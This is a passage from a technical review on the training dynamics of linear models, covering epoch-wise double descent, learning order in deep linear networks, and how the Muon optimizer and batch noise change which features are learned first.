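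The theory works well for short and long training times but underestimates the effect of the noise between about t = 1 and t = 10 (1,000 to 10,000 steps). Veiga and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 inputs to check whether the small size of the tables caused this. The discrepancy shrank as the model grew well below the threshold, but they found no clear sign of this above it. They leave open whether a more accurate stochastic equation would help.

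A feedback that the calculation omits probably accounts for part of the gap. The calculation takes the training error E from the noise-free path. In the stochastic equation, however, the spread of the weights increases E, and the larger E produces more noise. We can include this effect for late times below the threshold. The spread adds about pV to the training error, where V is its common value in all directions, so the balance becomes

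V = (γ/2)(E + pV), or V = (γE/2)/(1 − γp/2)

With 176 features and γ = 0.001, this makes the correction about 10% larger. With γ = 1/d, the product γp is the fraction of inputs that the model uses, so the omitted part does not shrink as the model grows. The omitted part also increases with the number of features, which fits the larger discrepancy above the threshold. At γ = 2/p, the denominator reaches zero and the spread becomes infinite. This step size is close to the critical one that Valeyre found for independent inputs and fresh examples.

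## Why can test error fall, rise and fall again during one run?

On noisy data, test error usually falls while a model learns the signal and rises once it begins to fit the noise. In some runs it later falls again. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported this behaviour in deep neural networks. It is usually called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. A linear model can produce the same curve, and in a linear model we can trace each part of the curve to particular directions.

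### An example with two directions

In the analysis of early stopping, each direction had a bias term that falls during training and a noise term that rises. Multiplying both by the rate sᵢ gives the direction's contribution to the prediction error on new data, because an error in the weights matters more along a direction in which the inputs vary more. (This assumes many more examples than features, so that the rates match the variances in the population.) The contribution is

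Bᵢe^(−2sᵢt) + Nᵢ(1 − e^(−sᵢt))²

where the signal Bᵢ is the error before training and the noise cost Nᵢ is the error that remains after full training.

In this example, a fast direction has rate 1 and a slow one has rate 0.01. Both have a signal of 1, but the error from fitting noise is 1 in the fast direction and 0.1 in the slow one. The last column of the table shows what happens if that error is 1 in both.

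| Training time t | Error, fast direction | Error, slow direction | Total | Total with equal noise costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

By t = 5, the model has finished learning and then overfitting along the fast direction, but it has barely started learning along the slow one. Learning along the slow direction then lowers the total test error to 1.09. Stopping when the error first began to rise would leave it at 1.49.

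When noise adds the same amount of error in each direction, the total test error still falls a second time, reaching 1.50 at about t = 70, but then climbs back to 2. The second descent therefore lasts only if the slow direction is informative and relatively free of noise.

A single direction cannot do this. Its error is a parabola in e^(−sᵢt), which shrinks steadily, so the error has at most one minimum. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, derive a condition that two directions must meet. Let ρ = N/(B + N) for each direction. If training starts from zero, a second descent requires

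ln(2/ρ_fast)/s_fast < ln(1/ρ_slow)/s_slow

The left side is the time when the fast direction's rising error begins to level off, and the right side is the time when the slow direction's error is lowest. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the slow rate in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the condition would hold, but the total error would have only one minimum. A second descent appears once the fast rate is about three times the slow one, though it is barely visible at that ratio.

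### Ordinary noise and the number of directions

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, had already explained epoch-wise double descent as a sum of such curves. They prove that, for linear regression on independent Gaussian features with far more examples than features, the test risk is close to this sum with high probability. In their example, two features have variances 1 and 0.0225 and true weights 1.5 and 10. Both features carry the same signal, 2.25, but the second takes 44 times as long to learn.

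Their model has ordinary label noise with variance σ², which adds a noise error of σ²/n in every direction, fast or slow. Their example therefore belongs in the last column of the table, and the error must eventually rise again. Ordinary noise can also produce the lasting second descent if there are more fast directions than slow ones. For example, ten fast directions that share a signal of 1 and have a noise error of 0.1 each, plus one slow direction, give exactly the "Total" column.

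Heckel and Yilmaz also show how to remove the double descent by giving each feature its own step size, chosen so that all the errors reach their minimum at the same time. In the two-direction example, stopping then would give a total error of 0.59, about half of the best value in the table. The second descent therefore occurs because directions with different rates reach their minimum errors at different times, so no single stopping time is best for all of them. The exact formula for the step sizes requires the true weights, so in practice one would have to find the step sizes by trial and error.

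### Noise that spares the slow directions

The weak features model does not produce epoch-wise double descent. Its inputs all have the same variance, so a weight error of a given size adds the same amount to the test error in every direction, and noise adds σ²/(nsᵢ) along direction i. The slow directions, which have the smallest sᵢ, are therefore the noisiest, but a lasting second descent needs the opposite.

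*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) confirms that ordinary noise gives no second descent in this model, at any noise strength or ratio of features to examples. Stephenson and Lee then restrict the noise to directions with rates of at least 1, the average rate under the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the slower directions carry signal but no noise.

Their formula is easy to evaluate at p = n, where 39% of the directions have noise. The next table gives its values for true weights of length 1 and zero starting weights, leaving out the noise in the new example.

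| Noise variance along the fast directions | Error at first minimum | Error at peak | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

With little noise, the error falls throughout training. With moderate noise, the error descends a second time and ends below its first minimum, so training to the end is better than stopping early. With strong noise, the second descent ends above the first minimum, so early stopping is best. Stephenson and Lee map these cases in a phase diagram, with p/n on one axis and the noise on the other. A fourth case, ordinary overfitting without a second descent, occurs away from p = n, where the slowest rates are not as slow.

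The noise in this model is chosen to produce the effect. To justify this choice, Stephenson and Lee argue informally that randomly changing some labels disturbs some directions more than others. Their argument does not show that it leaves the slow directions undisturbed, and they leave open which kind of noise best describes a real network.

### The test on ResNet-18

The model nevertheless makes predictions that we can test in a neural network. Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave between 0 and 10% of the training images random labels, varied the network's width, and averaged the test error over ten random seeds.

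Without label noise, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrowest networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. The standard network and a wider one showed a small peak at 2.5% label noise, about as large as the random jitter in the error, and strong double descent above that level. The error was lowest at the end of training with up to 5% noise in the standard network and up to 7.5% in the wider one. At 10%, the first minimum was lower than the second.

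These results match the order of cases in the phase diagram. In the linear model, the effect disappears again when p is much larger than n. This prediction remains unconfirmed because the effect persisted even in the widest ResNet. Stephenson and Lee suggest that their networks may not have been large enough.

They also tried to remove the slow features themselves by training the network on images that contained only the 100 largest principal components, the directions in which the pixel values vary most. These components account for 90% of the variance. With this change, the double descent disappeared. (The label noise in this experiment is 10% according to the paper's text and 20% according to a figure caption.) The network could still fit the training labels, but its test error was higher, as one would expect if the discarded components were informative.

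This is only suggestive. A deep network transforms its inputs, so a small principal component of the pixels need not be slow to learn. The test images also kept all their components, so part of the extra error may come from testing the network on sharper images than it was trained on.

### Unlearned features as noise

In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) divide the features of a linear model into two groups, one with 100 times the scale of the other. They say the larger-scale features are learned 100 times faster, but their formula multiplies training time by the square of the scale, so the rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

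The derivation of the test error formula replaces gradient descent at time t with ridge regression at penalty 1/t, then applies the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is generally not rigorous. Simulations agreed with the formula. In this analysis, the fast features cause the test error to fall and then rise, and the slow features cause it to fall again. If their scales differ by a factor of 100,000, the slow features take so long to learn that only ordinary overfitting is visible.

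The formulas in the main part of their paper assume noiseless labels. A second descent is possible even then, because slow features the model has not yet learned act as noise for the fast ones, just as missing inputs do in the weak features model. Suppose there are 400 examples, 200 fast features and 100 slow ones, and each group accounts for half of the target's variance. While the slow features remain unlearned, the test-risk formula for weak features applies to the fast group, with an effective noise variance of 0.5. The error falls from 1 to about 0.71 at t = 1.2, then rises back to 1 by the time the model has fitted the training data as well as it can with the fast features. Much later the model learns the slow features, and the error falls to zero.

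Pezeshki and colleagues compared their formula with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaging over 50 random seeds and varying the strength of the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network learned without overfitting. With intermediate weight decay, test error fell and then rose, and with weak weight decay it showed double descent. The linear formula produced the same three patterns.

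In the two-direction example, a penalty of λ = 1 gives a ridge fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) that stops the fast direction exactly at its best value, so the total error falls to 1.48 and stays there. With λ = 0.3, the error falls to 1.49, rises to about 1.59 and then hardly changes, because the slow direction can reach only 3% of its least-squares value. Without a penalty, the slow direction approaches its full least-squares value, which produces the second descent.

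The match with the ResNet is only qualitative. The network's error is the share of images it misclassifies, while the formula's is a squared error. The experiment also does not identify any particular image feature as slow. Pezeshki and colleagues say that capturing finer details would require nonlinear models with several layers.

### Is it learning speed or model complexity?

Nakkiran and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as, roughly, the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training and larger networks both increase this number. They hypothesize that raising the complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also sets out this hypothesis. A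 single long run can pass from the first regime to the second, with a peak in test error in between. On this view, double descent during training and double descent in the number of features are the same phenomenon.

The timing of the peak supports these explanations. According to OpenAI's summary, *Deep double descent*, the peak comes where models can barely fit the training set. The effect of network size also supports them. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels for up to 4,000 epochs. Only networks wide enough to fit the training data showed a second descent.

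For linear models, though, complexity cannot fully explain the pattern. Two weights can fit only two arbitrary examples exactly, so in the two-direction example with thousands of examples, the effective complexity stays far below n throughout. The test error still rises between t = 0.7 and t = 5. Heckel and Yilmaz emphasise that a model does not need surplus parameters to show epoch-wise double descent.

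As the number of parameters grows, the variance of the predictions between training sets rises and then falls, which accounts for the second descent in that case. But when they trained a five-layer convolutional network, they found that the variance only rises over the course of training. This agrees with the two-direction example, in which the noise terms never decrease and the second descent comes entirely from signal learned late.

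Stephenson and Lee raise two further objections. Under the hypothesis, we would expect double descent at every noise level, but they found none below 2.5%. They also changed the training procedure so that, at each point in training, they replaced the last layer's weights with an estimate of their eventual values and left the other layers unchanged. There was then no double descent at any noise level from 0 to 40%, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than under standard training. They call this, strictly speaking, a counterexample. That seems too strong, since the hypothesis requires the error to fall on both sides of the critical region but does not clearly require it to rise in between. The experiment does show that a network can pass through this region without harm.

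Studies also disagree about which layers learn slowly. In the five-layer network, Heckel and Yilmaz found that the last layer learns faster than the convolutional layers, and they removed the double descent by giving the last layer a smaller step size. In ResNet-18, they removed it by reducing the step size in the later half of the layers. Stephenson and Lee instead sped up the last layer by moving it straight to its final weights, reasoning that early layers settle quickly while the last ones go on learning. Both interventions change the relative speeds of the layers, so both are compatible with the general idea that double descent arises when parts of a network learn at different speeds.

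*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that the earlier layers' representation of the images gets worse while test error rises. The last layer also uses that representation poorly, because a new output layer trained on correct labels would still classify better than the network's own. Removing the label noise eliminated both problems and the double descent.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain the second descent, because such differences do not account for how a model that has fitted all the noise can predict so well. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The deepest network learned only the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs, then fitted the wrong labels too while its test loss rose. After about 7,000 epochs its test loss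 fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels.

The two-direction example partly answers this, since its total error falls during the second descent even though the fast direction keeps all its noise. But Kubo and colleagues also found that, in the later layers, the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class moved apart, which let the network fit the wrong labels separately. A linear model with fixed features cannot reproduce this. The separation was not sufficient for a second descent, since the network of middle depth separated the two groups about as well and showed no second descent.

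Class proportions can matter as well as label noise. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. Double descent appeared with 7 million events in their natural, very unequal proportions, but not with 800,000 events divided equally. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. The two datasets also differ almost ninefold in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

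### A pattern that appears and disappears

In these examples, slow directions improve the model late in training. They can also hide something that the model has already learned. The model of Coeurdoux and colleagues has N inputs and N outputs, so its weights form a square matrix A. The true matrix is θvvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 and θ is the strength of the pattern. An eigenvalue of the symmetrised matrix A + Aᵀ reveals this pattern, but noise along the slow directions can make that eigenvalue disappear again.

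Noise alone produces eigenvalues that fill a continuous interval, called the bulk. An eigenvalue appears outside the bulk only if θ exceeds a critical strength, and its eigenvector then points partly along v. Mathematicians call this threshold the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

The critical strength changes during training. If all rates equal 1 and there are as many examples as inputs, it falls steadily towards 0.71. In the main example, where half the singular values are 1 and half are 0.1, it falls to 1.69 while the model learns the fast directions, then rises as the model fits noise in the slow directions. Solving the equations for infinite training time gives a final value of about 6.6.

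This leaves three regimes. A pattern with θ = 1 never becomes visible, one with θ = 10 appears and stays, and one with θ = 6 appears and later merges back into the bulk. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that these are the only possibilities. A proof would have to show that the critical strength either falls steadily or has a single minimum, but its formula is too complicated for that. They could show only that the critical strength falls steadily when the two singular values are almost equal.

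When a pattern disappears, its contribution to the weights is still growing towards its full value along every direction, but the noise has outgrown it. The disappearance is also a poor guide to test error. The noise in the weights ends up with 100 times as much variance in the slow directions as in the fast ones. If new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, they have only a hundredth as much variance along the slow directions, so noise in the slow and fast directions affects the predictions equally. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the connection with test error to future work. They measure success by the squared overlap between the separate eigenvector and v. For a pattern that disappears, this overlap peaked once, while the pattern was visible.

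In simulations of gradient flow with N = 500, averaged over 20 runs, the eigenvalues closely followed the predicted distribution from t = 0.1 to t = 2,000. Having fewer examples than inputs makes the pattern harder to find, partly because the frozen directions keep their random starting weights. With one example for every 100 inputs, the lowest critical strength rises from 1.69 to about 41.

The effect also occurs with more than two rates. In simulations with N = 400 and a power-law spectrum of values between 0.1 and 5, patterns of strength 2 and 3 appeared and then disappeared, one of strength 10 remained, and those of strength 1 or less never appeared. No formula is available for this case.

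Coeurdoux and colleagues also trained two small nonlinear models on the same kind of data, with θ = 15. The first was a two-layer network with the nonlinear function tanh between its layers. Separate eigenvalues appeared in both of its weight matrices at about t = 0.5 and had merged with the bulk by t = 20. The second was a single attention layer, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. It has three weight matrices: query, key and value. Only the value matrix, which affects the output linearly, behaved as the theory describes. Its separate eigenvalues were present from t = 2 to t = 50 and gone by t = 300. The query matrix had a weaker trace of the pattern, which faded slowly. The key matrix also developed separate eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors overlapped with v no more than random vectors would, so a separate eigenvalue is not by itself evidence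 that a model has learned the pattern.

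## What changes when the linear model has several layers or another optimizer?

A deep linear network multiplies its inputs by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinear function in between. The product of these matrices is a matrix, so the network can represent only functions that a one-layer model can. Training is different, however, because gradient flow changes each matrix separately, at a speed that depends on the others.

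The difference between one layer and two is clearest when the inputs are whitened, meaning that the columns of X are rotated and rescaled until XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. Every rate sᵢ is then 1, so by time t a one-layer model that starts from zero has learned the fraction 1 − e^(−t) of its final weight along every direction, whether the targets depend on that direction strongly or weakly. A two-layer network with small starting weights first learns the directions on which the targets depend most strongly.

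### Two layers and an S-shaped curve

To see this order, we need a model with several outputs. Let Y be a table of targets with one column for each output, and let the predictions be XW₁W₂. For whitened inputs, gradient flow on the squared error gives

dW₁/dt = (C − W₁W₂)W₂ᵀ and dW₂/dt = W₁ᵀ(C − W₁W₂), where C = XᵀY/n

The matrix C contains the average product of each feature with each output. Its singular value decomposition pairs combinations of features with combinations of outputs. Each pair now serves as a direction, and its singular value c is the direction's strength, which measures how strongly the pair links input to output.

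Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solve these equations for starting weights that are aligned with this decomposition. Each direction then has its own combination of hidden units, perpendicular to those of the other directions, with a weight a in the first layer and b in the second. The directions do not interact, and each obeys

da/dt = b(c − ab) and db/dt = a(c − ab)

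The network's overall weight along the direction is u = ab, which changes at the rate (a² + b²)(c − u). The squares a² and b² grow equally fast, so their difference stays constant. If the two layers start balanced, with a = b, they remain balanced. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(c − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows towards the limit of its food supply. Starting from u₀, its solution is

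u(t) = c / (1 + (c/u₀ − 1)e^(−2ct))

While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2c, so it barely changes at first, even when it is far from c. It grows fastest when it reaches c/2, at time ln(c/u₀ − 1)/(2c), and its growth then slows as it approaches c. The curve is S-shaped, whereas a one-layer model learns fastest at the start.

Suppose that rain and weekends are independent and that both features take the values 1 and −1. A model predicts how wet the street is and how full the park is. In suitable units, wetness is 3 times the rain feature and fullness equals the weekend feature, so the two strengths are 3 and 1. If both directions start from u₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half the rain strength at t = 1.33 and half the weekend strength at t = 3.45. A one-layer model that starts from zero reaches half of each strength at t = 0.69.

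| Training time t | One layer, either direction | Two layers, rain (c = 3) | Two layers, weekends (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 96% |

With more than one layer, the units of the outputs affect the order of learning. Measuring fullness in units ten times smaller would raise its strength from 1 to 10, and the network would learn the effect of weekends before that of rain. In a one-layer model, the same change would not affect the timing.

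The loss falls in steps. It starts near 5, drops to about 0.5 once the network has learned the effect of rain, and stays close to that value until the effect of weekends emerges. On this plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss could still fall. With only one hidden unit, the loss would stay at about 0.5 because the network can represent only one direction. Saxe and colleagues note that a narrow hidden layer ends up with as many of the strongest directions as it can represent, because every other fixed point is unstable.

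Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with C. To check whether this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Its learning curves came reasonably close to the formula. So did those of a network with the nonlinear function tanh, although the researchers expect this to depend on the task.

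The same reduction works for more layers. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, review the case of equal weights z in every layer, which obey dz/dt = z^(L−1)(c − z^L) when there are L layers. The product u = z^L then follows

du/dt = L·u^(2 − 2/L)·(c − u)

With L = 1, this is the one-layer equation for whitened inputs. With L = 3 and the same starting value of 0.001, the half-way times for the two directions are 3.1 and 9.1, so the third layer increases both times and slightly widens the relative gap between them.

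### Larger and less balanced starting weights

The difference a² − b² stays constant even if the layers start unbalanced. Let κ be half its size. Then a² + b² = 2√(u² + κ²), and the equation becomes

du/dt = 2√(u² + κ²)·(c − u)

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives the same square root for a network with one hidden unit, along with a second equation for the angle between the first-layer weights and the target.

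When κ is much larger than u, the square root is nearly constant, and every direction approaches its final value at the relative rate 2κ. This is the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer hardly changes and the network trains like a one-layer model. When κ is much smaller than u, training again follows the logistic equation, and the network learns strong directions before weak ones. Kunin and colleagues conclude that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers.

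*Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (Tu, Aranguri and Jacot, 2024) shows that ordinary random starting weights lead to nearly the same formula for hidden layers much wider than the input and output. In this version, κ is the variance of the starting weights times the number of hidden units. The next table gives the half-way times when u starts at zero.

| κ | Half-way time for c = 3 | Half-way time for c = 1 |
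|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.45 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Since κ matters only relative to u, one network can be in different regimes along different directions. All directions of a wide network start out lazy. Learning then speeds up along those whose weights grow past κ and continues at the lazy rate along the others.

The lazy start is useful because it aligns the network with its task. In a perfectly balanced network, κ is zero, and a direction that starts with a negative weight rises to zero and gets stuck there. With random signs, this would happen to half of the directions. When κ is positive, these directions continue past zero.

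Tu and colleagues apply this to denoising. The target is a large matrix with a few strong directions, and the network trains on a noisy copy of it. A network that stays lazy throughout fits the noise as fast as the signal, so its error never becomes small. With smaller starting weights, the network learns the strong directions first. In an experiment with five strong directions, the error was lowest in a short interval before the network fitted the rest. Early stopping here separates directions by their strength instead of by the variance of the inputs. Even smaller starting weights make the lowest error smaller, but training takes longer to reach it.

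Starting from small weights does not guarantee that a network learns the strongest directions first. Wendin and Altafini point out that in a balanced network with separate directions, this order is certain only if all directions start from the same value. If weekends start from 0.1 and rain from 0.001, the network reaches the halfway point for weekends at t = 1.10, before it does for rain at t = 1.33. In their simulations from small random weights, networks typically learned the directions one at a time, from strongest to weakest. They leave open whether this always happens when the directions interact.

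### A single output and unequal input variances

The weak features model has only one output, so C is a single column with one singular value. With whitened inputs, all features therefore share one S-shaped learning curve. At any moment, a two-layer network has learned the same fraction of every true weight, so it learns a feature with a tiny true weight no later than one with a large weight. The order in which it learns strong and weak directions therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to strong and weak features.

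In a diagonal network, each feature has its own chain of weights. With whitened inputs, the product of the weights in each chain follows a logistic equation, in which the feature's true weight sets both the growth rate and the final value. The network therefore learns features with small true weights last.

A network with a single output can also learn in more than one phase if its inputs have unequal variances. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) study a two-layer network whose inputs have variance 21 along one direction and 1 along all others. In their main example, the true weight vector has length 1, with a component of 0.3 along the high-variance direction and about 0.95 perpendicular to it.

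After an initial plateau, the weights grow rapidly along Xᵀy/n, the correlation of the inputs with the output. This vector has a component of 6.3 along the high-variance direction and only 0.95 across it, so the network at first learns mainly the weight along the high-variance direction. When this growth levels off, the weight across that direction is about 0.05 instead of 0.95. The weights then change direction sharply, and the network learns the remainder without a second plateau. The strength of the correlation determines the speed of the first phase. The time needed for the second phase is roughly inversely proportional to the input variance along the direction of the correction, much as in a one-layer model.

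Depth changes the order of learning but not where the weights end up. When features outnumber examples, a fully connected linear network with one output and small starting weights converges close to the shortest solution, as a one-layer model does. Watanabe and colleagues derive a formula for the test error of that solution and confirm it by training two-layer networks with 3,000 inputs. For equal variances, the formula matches the result of Belkin and colleagues. Adding such a layer would therefore barely change the test-risk curve of the fully trained weak features model.

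One can also train the hidden layers only partly, then fit a new output layer to their features. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what a single gradient step contributes to such a fit. They take one step in a very wide deep linear network, then use ridge regression on the features in one of its hidden layers.

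The step stretches these features along one direction, which aligns them better with the targets. The added term grows with the square of the step size and with the depth of the layer, in the proportions 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers. Ridge regression on the new features gives the same predictions as on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This reverses part of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but also amplifies noise.

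For inputs of equal variance, as in the Gaussian weak features model, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no combination of step size and penalty beats the best ridge regression on the original inputs. The step can help if one input direction has a much higher variance and carries enough of the signal. With one example for every five inputs and a variance of 21 along the special direction, their condition guarantees an improvement when the squared true weight along that direction is between 0.09 and 0.58 times the noise variance.

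### Muon and the loss of the strong-first order

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It combines the current gradient with part of the previous steps (momentum), then changes the non-zero singular values of the resulting matrix to approximately 1. A gradient with singular values 0.09 and 0.03 thus becomes an update that moves about equally far along both directions. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), Muon's speed has made it one of the new default optimizers, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V4.

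In a one-layer model with a single output, equalising the gradient's singular values changes the length of each step but not its direction, because the gradient is a vector and has only one singular value. In the limit of small steps and without momentum, the weights therefore follow the same path as under gradient flow, at a different speed.

In the two-layer model, the order of learning changes. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse spectral gradient flow, a simplified Muon with exact singular values, no momentum and infinitely small steps. They credit the main result to Vasudeva and colleagues. For an aligned and balanced start, the weights a and b along every unfinished direction grow at speed 1, whatever its strength. The product is therefore

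u(t) = (√u₀ + t)²

until it reaches c. From u₀ = 0.001, the network finishes the direction of strength 1 at t = 0.97 and the direction of strength 3 at t = 1.70. The weaker direction finishes first because both grow equally fast and it has less far to go.

Spectral flow removes the plateaus, because tiny weights no longer have to grow exponentially before the network can learn a direction. It also removes the interval in which early stopping could separate signal from noise. Suppose a third direction of strength 0.01 consists only of noise. Under gradient flow, the network has fitted half of this noise at about t = 110, long after it has learned the other two directions. Under spectral flow, it has fitted all of the noise by t = 0.07.

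Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for similar effects with the full Muon optimizer. They trained a classifier on MNIST images of handwritten digits and added to each image one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so the classifier could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it relied mostly on the shape for much longer than with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. With Muon, it used the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the shape. When the pixel was much brighter, Muon gave the higher best accuracy on images without it. The theory predicts this reversal, because SGD learns the dominant feature first even when that feature is misleading.

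Another experiment used a deep linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs, loosely modelled on a system that handles text, images and sound. The task was to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors. Each input source encoded the numbers in its own way, and all sources shared one 64-by-64 hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. When trained with SGD, the network also worked on the 35 combinations left out of training, and its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task requires. When trained with spectral gradient descent, it fitted the training combinations equally well but mostly failed on the others, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

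A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, gave a similar result. It was trained to continue sequences that counted around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not do this well. The model trained with SGD relied more on one of its heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, whereas the model trained with Muon used them more equally. For a simplified attention layer, Dragutinović and colleagues prove that gradient flow learns one head at a time and spectral flow learns all of them together.

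These tasks are small, and two of them withhold exactly the cases where a shared solution helps. They show that equal learning can be harmful, but not how often this happens when large models are trained.

### How small batches bring the order back

The analysis of spectral flow assumes that each step uses the gradient on all the data. With small batches, the gradient is noisy, and Muon equalises the singular values after the noise has entered. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that this noise largely restores the order of learning in which strong features come first.

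Along a single direction, spectral flow uses only the sign of the remaining gap c − u, so a gap of 3 and a gap of 1 produce the same update. If the gap has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 added to it, the sign is positive 62% of the time for the larger gap and 54% for the smaller one, so the average updates are 0.24 and 0.08. The noise makes the average update nearly proportional to the gap again. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update is proportional to the gap with or without mean-zero noise.

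For strong noise, and after a change in the unit of time, Jacobs and Burkholz obtain

du/dt = √u·(c − u)

The factor √u replaces the u of the logistic equation, so a small starting weight delays learning along a direction less. The next table uses strengths 3 and 1 with u₀ = 0.001, except for the one-layer model, which starts from zero.

| Training method, with whitened inputs | Progress along the weak direction when the strong one is half-way |
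|---|---|
| One layer, gradient flow | 50% |
| Two layers, gradient flow | 1.4% |
| Two layers, spectral flow on all the data | 100% |
| Two layers, spectral flow with strong noise | 24% |

The formula thus predicts that noise restores the order of learning but not the long delays. In simulations of Muon with small batches, however, the delays were much more pronounced. Jacobs and Burkholz suspect that their noise model is too simple, because it spreads noise evenly over all directions while real batches concentrate it in a few. They also assume that the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss. Adding layers strengthens the order, and for a very deep network the noisy equation approaches the logistic one.

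In a diagonal network, the optimizer can also change the final weights. In the rain example with umbrellas on exactly the rainy days, coded as 2 and −2, the weights fit the data when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. A one-layer model that starts from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.2, 0.4). A two-layer diagonal network under gradient flow, started from vanishingly small weights, minimises the sum of absolute values, so it ends at (0, 0.5) and gives rain no weight. Under noisy spectral flow, the same network minimises the sum of the absolute values raised to the power 1.5, which gives (0.11, 0.44). With L layers, this power is 1 + 1/L, so deeper networks concentrate the weight on fewer features.

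Jacobs and Burkholz tested this preference with a 20-layer diagonal network and a target that depended on only five features. Training with all the data in each update reached a low training loss but spread the weight over many features. Training with small batches recovered the five features, as did training with large batches and artificial noise, even when the noise had infinite variance.

The evidence from larger models is less direct and uses effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet with Muon, the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, and by only 0.3% when the learning rate increased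 too. Both increases in the language model clearly exceed the variation between runs, but they are tiny, and the rank at the end of training does not show the order in which a model learned its features.

### Weak and rare features

A feature that appears in only 1% of the examples varies little across the data, so its variance and its average product with the output are both small. Gradient flow therefore learns it slowly, whether the model has one layer or two. Spectral flow on all the data removes this disadvantage because it moves equally far along common and rare directions.

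Supporters of Muon regard this as its main advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues cite two studies in which Muon learned common and rare items more evenly. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimizers on data with classes of very unequal size, and Wang and colleagues trained transformers to memorise biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies. Wang and colleagues also found that Muon did better than Adam, the usual optimizer for language models.

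Dragutinović and colleagues accept these results but question whether learning everything evenly is always desirable. A model has to learn a rare fact about one person separately, because the fact doesn't follow from any general rule. In the counting task, however, learning each step size separately prevented the model from finding the rule. They see the strong-first order as a built-in curriculum, in which a model tries simple solutions before complicated ones. Controlling the order in which the weights learned fixed Muon's performance on the counting task, but presenting the training data in a helpful order did not.

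Jacobs and Burkholz argue that batch size matters as well as the choice of optimizer, because the same optimizer can learn features simultaneously when batches are large and one after another when they are small. By their account, Muon should be run with large batches if the goal is to learn weak features early, and with small ones if the goal is to find simple structure first. They did not measure how batch size affects the learning of rare facts. It is also difficult to compare Muon directly with SGD on large language models because, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows how to train such models stably with SGD.

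## Do neural networks pick up features in this order?

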